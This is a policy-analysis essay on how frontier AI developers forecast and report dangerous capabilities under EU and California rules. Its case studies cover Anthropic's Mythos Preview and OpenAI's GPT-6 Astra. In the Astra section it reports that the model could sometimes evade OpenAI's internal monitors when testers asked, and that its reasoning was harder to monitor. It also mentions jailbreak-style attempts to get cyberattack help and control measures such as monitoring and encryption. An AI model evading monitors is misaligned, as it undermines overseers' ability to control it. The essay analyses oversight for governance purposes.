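AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and, unlike the earlier ranges, no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

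The results exaggerate what an ordinary attacker could do, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The ranges also differ too much to calculate a rate of progress from them. Still, in mid-April the best model could beat a weakly defended network less than a third of the time. A developer that filed a yearly forecast then would not have had to replace it until April 2027, even though by December it would have misled any official still using it to plan.

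Trend estimates aged just as fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warned that its longest tasks were too few, and by then too easy, to show whether this was a new trend. A forecast can therefore expire because its test can no longer measure the models' progress, even if nobody knows how far they have gone beyond it.

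### When to update

With a fixed filing calendar, the developer can't choose a flattering moment to file, officials can plan their reading, and a missing document is obvious. The forecast can also be due before the board settles its budget. But a yearly filing would have missed most of what happened in 2026.

Updates triggered by events arrive when officials need them. For example, test results prompted OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking ability, and OpenAI also expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. But these updates depend on the developer noticing the event and admitting that it counts. If the trigger is "a material change", silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody ran the test, or that the company's lawyers decided the change wasn't material.

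A workable mandate would combine three kinds of update:

| Update | When | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | Once a year, two months before the board sets the budget | New dates and probabilities for every risk, with reasons and scores for past forecasts |
| Short check | Every three months | Current probabilities, with a sentence on each change or a signed statement that nothing has changed |
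| Event update | Within two weeks of a listed event | New figures for the affected risk, and any safeguard work they trigger |

The list of events should be specific enough for an auditor to check against the test logs. For Heron's developer, it might include:

- any model, released or not, getting into four networks;
- a new version of an existing model, or a new way of running it, getting into two more networks than before;
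- a change of more than a quarter in the computing budget;
- another company's model reaching an equivalent tier;
- any model getting into nine of the ten networks, since the test will soon be too easy.

The second event covers cases like the newer version of Mythos Preview, which a rule tied to product launches could miss. The quarterly check covers events that nobody thought to list. The signature makes it risky to stay silent about a result, because an employee who signs that nothing has changed can't later claim to have been unsure whether the result was material.

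The workload is manageable if the checks stay short. Seven companies with four risks each would send the AI Office 112 quarterly figures a year. Officials could skim most of them and focus on those that changed by more than ten percentage points, or that did not change when the outside forecast did.

The office should keep every version of a forecast and score each one for as long as it was in force. Otherwise, developers could file a complacent figure and correct it at the last minute. In January 2027, Heron's developer gave a 20 percent chance that a model would get into five networks by the end of June. Suppose it raises this to 30 percent on 1 April, after a model gets into four, and a model then gets into five on 30 June. The first forecast scores 0.64 for 90 days and the second scores 0.49 for 91 days, an average of 0.56. If the developer had waited until 1 June to raise its forecast,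 the average would have been 0.62. The difference in score is small, but the dates would show that officials had one month's warning instead of three.

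## Judging what AI developers have filed

Scoring developers' forecasts fairly will take years, so anyone judging a filing now has to rely on what it contains and when the company wrote it. Five checks cover most of the ways the oil-spill plans, viability statements and safety cases went wrong. The table applies them to the filing by Heron's developer.

| Check | Why Heron's filing passes | What would fail |
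|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a dated forecast that could prove wrong? | It gives a 60 percent chance of a model getting into five networks by 31 March 2028. | "We expect capabilities to advance rapidly." |
| Is it specific to this company? | It relies on the developer's own test results and computing budget. | A text that a rival could sign without changing a word |
| Does it name an action and an owner? | The head of security must start a $21 million programme once the chance reaches 10 percent. | "We may consider further safeguards as appropriate." |
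| Did it come before the decision it supposedly shaped? | The board approved the plan before the company ordered anything. | A report that staff began drafting after managers had fixed the launch date |
| Has it changed when the evidence changed? | The developer raised its estimate after a model got into four networks. | The same figures as last year, despite a surprising test result |

A reader can check the forecast, the company-specific detail and the planned action from the document alone. A quick test for specific detail is to replace the company's name with a rival's and see whether any sentence becomes false. To tell whether the filing came before the decision, the reader needs dates from other sources, such as a customer contract or the first equipment order.

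A regulator needs the old version of a filing to check whether it has changed, and companies sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected 43 labelled versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with unnumbered replacements, and compared the changes in the text with each developer's account of them. It classed each change as announced, partly announced or silent. A regulator that saves every file could do the same. An alert service is no substitute for saving the files. ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's framework page in September, but only the page's presentation had changed, and OpenAI keeps the framework itself in a separate file.

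Failing a check doesn't always mean that a filing is bad. For example, a developer that can't forecast a risk and honestly explains why will still fail the first check. Passing all five also doesn't prove that the mandate changed anything.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies released after promising at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, rated each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and combined the results into a weighted score.

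Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and OpenAI was second at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, xAI 16 and Cohere 8, the lowest. The median was 18. A composite of the best text on each criterion, from any company, would score 51 percent, so companies could promise much more than they do by adopting commitments others have already made. But 24 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

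The researchers gave companies less credit for writing "we may consider" than "we will". They found noncommittal wording around some of the biggest decisions, and most companies leave themselves discretion over whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Only Microsoft explicitly makes named groups of senior executives responsible for managing risks.

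Nine of the twelve frameworks, however, scored at least 50 percent on explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. A supervisor can therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the people named in the procedure saw the test results before they approved the release.

The study's main limit is that it scores only what companies write, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The study also gives credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Rankings that also count conduct can look quite different. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Meta is one point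 ahead on SaferAI's measure of wording.

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because several governance scores differ by up to four points between the study's table and its discussion, and because SaferAI had helped G42, which came third overall, write its framework. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately benchmarked a young industry against much older ones.

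### Timeline estimates in the public frameworks

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a form, based on the EU Code, that a developer could use to publish a usable timeline estimate. For each risk, the developer fills in the chance of exceeding its current highest tier within a stated number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. One example tier, which an outsider could test, is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

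Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains such an estimate. For the other two companies in the table, the framework versions are those listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Stelling and colleagues quote both frameworks at length and report no timeline estimate in either, but they did not match their criteria to the Code.

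| Company | Document | Timeline estimate | Nearest thing to a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | None | Public goals for its own safety work |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | None | A commitment to record what would undermine its case for accepting a risk |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | None reported | Definitions of critical capability levels |
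| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None reported | A possible staff survey on "important future developments in AI" |

The Code lets signatories keep their estimates out of public summaries, so none of this shows that a company has broken it. OpenAI describes its document as the public summary of its EU framework, so the full version may well contain dates. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company meets its legal duties through separate documents. In practice, only the AI Office can apply the first check.

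Even if the companies published dates, the definitions of the tiers would make their forecasts hard to score. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who forecast in March when Anthropic would reach it would now have to choose which definition to score the forecast against. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That may be the right way to decide whether to release a model, but it makes a forecast harder to score.

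### Versions before and after the duties began

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them, and California's began on 1 January 2026. Companies were already revising their frameworks, so the laws didn't necessarily cause later changes. The best clue that they did is new text that covers something in the law the company had previously left out.

OpenAI's documents show this most clearly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised in April of that year, covers three areas of dangerous capability. The revision dropped persuasion, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it as a "sharper focus" on the most important risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet California and EU rules, covers four areas, including harmful manipulation. It also adopts California's thresholds for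 deaths and damage, promises a changelog within 30 days of a material update, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes. These additions would be hard to explain without the law.

It is less clear how much the additions achieve. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. The Code requires tiers for this risk, so the AI Office should check whether the full framework has them. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, which suits a compliance text but is little evidence that engineers use it.

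In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It argued that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. The law did not prevent this because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

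Anthropic published its reasons for doing this, chiefly that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. These two views can both be right. The new version of the policy also added risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says that by April it had met two of those goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. This is evidence that public goals can prompt work without a mandate, although Anthropic chose the goals itself, and launching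 a project is easier than finishing one.

Anthropic had also loosened its policy before any legal duty applied. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained in its public changelog that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere, so readers can examine and dispute its reasoning.

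Google DeepMind and xAI weakened the wording of their frameworks soon after the EU duties began, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025 it replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". It had also said that it "will" update its safety cases through further testing, but now says that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. It also removed its draft's numerical danger thresholds, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded those for cyberattacks.

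Companies have a reason to soften promises that a regulator may soon enforce, and the timing fits that explanation. It fits commercial pressure just as well, particularly in xAI's case, and two companies are too few to distinguish between the explanations. But the EU duties did not prevent the weakening in the year before enforcement began.

Companies have also influenced lawmakers. When Anthropic backed the Code, it noted that the mandatory frameworks build on its own policy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that the American laws leave developers wide discretion over what to report about internal use. It bases many of its suggested report contents on what companies such as Anthropic had already published. A filing can therefore match the law closely because the company was doing the same thing before the law existed.

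### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

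No dated public forecast preceded this decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April. The policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks, and its changelog lists no cyberattack threshold since the February rewrite. The April version clarified that Anthropic might consider pausing a release even when its formal commitments didn't require it. That allowed the restriction but didn't specify the risk, the action or who would be responsible. If Anthropic privately extrapolated the trend, it would have expected this level of ability in about November.

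The action was substantial because Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest kind of model. It selected organisations that could fix their own software, which fits the stated purpose, though a company might also restrict a launch because it was short of computing power or wanted publicity.

Anthropic would probably have done the same without a mandate. It had restricted Claude Opus 4 under its own policy in May 2025, before either set of duties began. In April 2026 the AI Office still couldn't fine anyone, and California's maximum fine was tiny compared with the sales at stake. But the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for California covers cyberattacks and has a system of tiers, and somebody inside the company may have used it to argue for the restriction.

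Three records would come close to settling this:

- the launch plan from before the hacking tests, which would show whether Anthropic had intended a general release;
- the first memo proposing restricted access, with its date, its author and any legal duty it cited;
- any estimate that Anthropic had sent the AI Office of when it would reach the next cyber tier.

The mandate changed the decision if Anthropic had planned a general release and the memo relied on the compliance framework's tiers. It didn't change the decision if Anthropic's security staff proposed the restriction because of the test results and the lawyers added a reference to the framework afterwards.

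### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI left a much fuller public trail for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyberattack ability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Published its legal framework, whose top cyber tier closely matches the "Critical" definition |
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra |
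| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

OpenAI had not published a date for the danger's arrival. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August conclusion to test results from "the past few days" and to expert assessments. OpenAI therefore detected the change quickly, but this does not show that it foresaw the change. Its definition of the danger passes the check on timing, since it existed at least ten weeks before the tests.

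As part of its response, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to the same post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model, introduced monitoring that could call in staff to stop a task, and required the model to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release.

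There are also reasons for doubt. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating and 28 days after first concluding that it couldn't rule the rating out. It did not publish the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the previous model's 59 percent, but that still left 8.5 percent for the other layers of protection to stop.

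Yet the documents contain information that a company writing only for appearances would have left out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how one of its most reassuring tests related to the model's training, and to warn that a lack of observed failures did not establish reliability. This is a good sign on the fifth check.

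The legal mandate probably did not cause most of this. OpenAI credits its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and, according to the system card, required safeguards even for internal use. The company had described similar preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching a biological threshold. The attack on Hugging Face gave it another strong reason to act. The legal framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and applies to internal use only in some cases, so it does not explain well why the company paused internal work.

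The law may still have affected how quickly and openly OpenAI acted. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra four days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and in the same month that California began investigating the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position risks more by withholding an alarming test result.

The most useful record would be the timeline estimate in OpenAI's full EU framework. OpenAI had released models covered by the Code before August, including GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards were disputed. The AI Office should therefore hold an estimate of when OpenAI expected to pass its highest cyber tier, and could compare it with the date when managers first approved the extra encryption and monitoring. If the estimate was 2027, the forecast was wrong and the tests prompted the protection. If the estimate was late summer 2026 and managers approved the protection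 in the spring because of it, the forecast changed a decision. It is also possible that the estimate was accurate but work began only after the August tests. The August post gives some support to the first and third possibilities, because it describes stricter controls that OpenAI was still putting in place. The original launch schedule and the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such decisions, would show how much the company delayed and who asked for the delay.

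The AI Office also has reason to ask OpenAI about its next estimate. Astra appears to have reached the highest of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's public framework, and the Code requires at least one tier above the level a company's models have reached. OpenAI therefore needs to add a fourth tier and estimate when its models will reach it.
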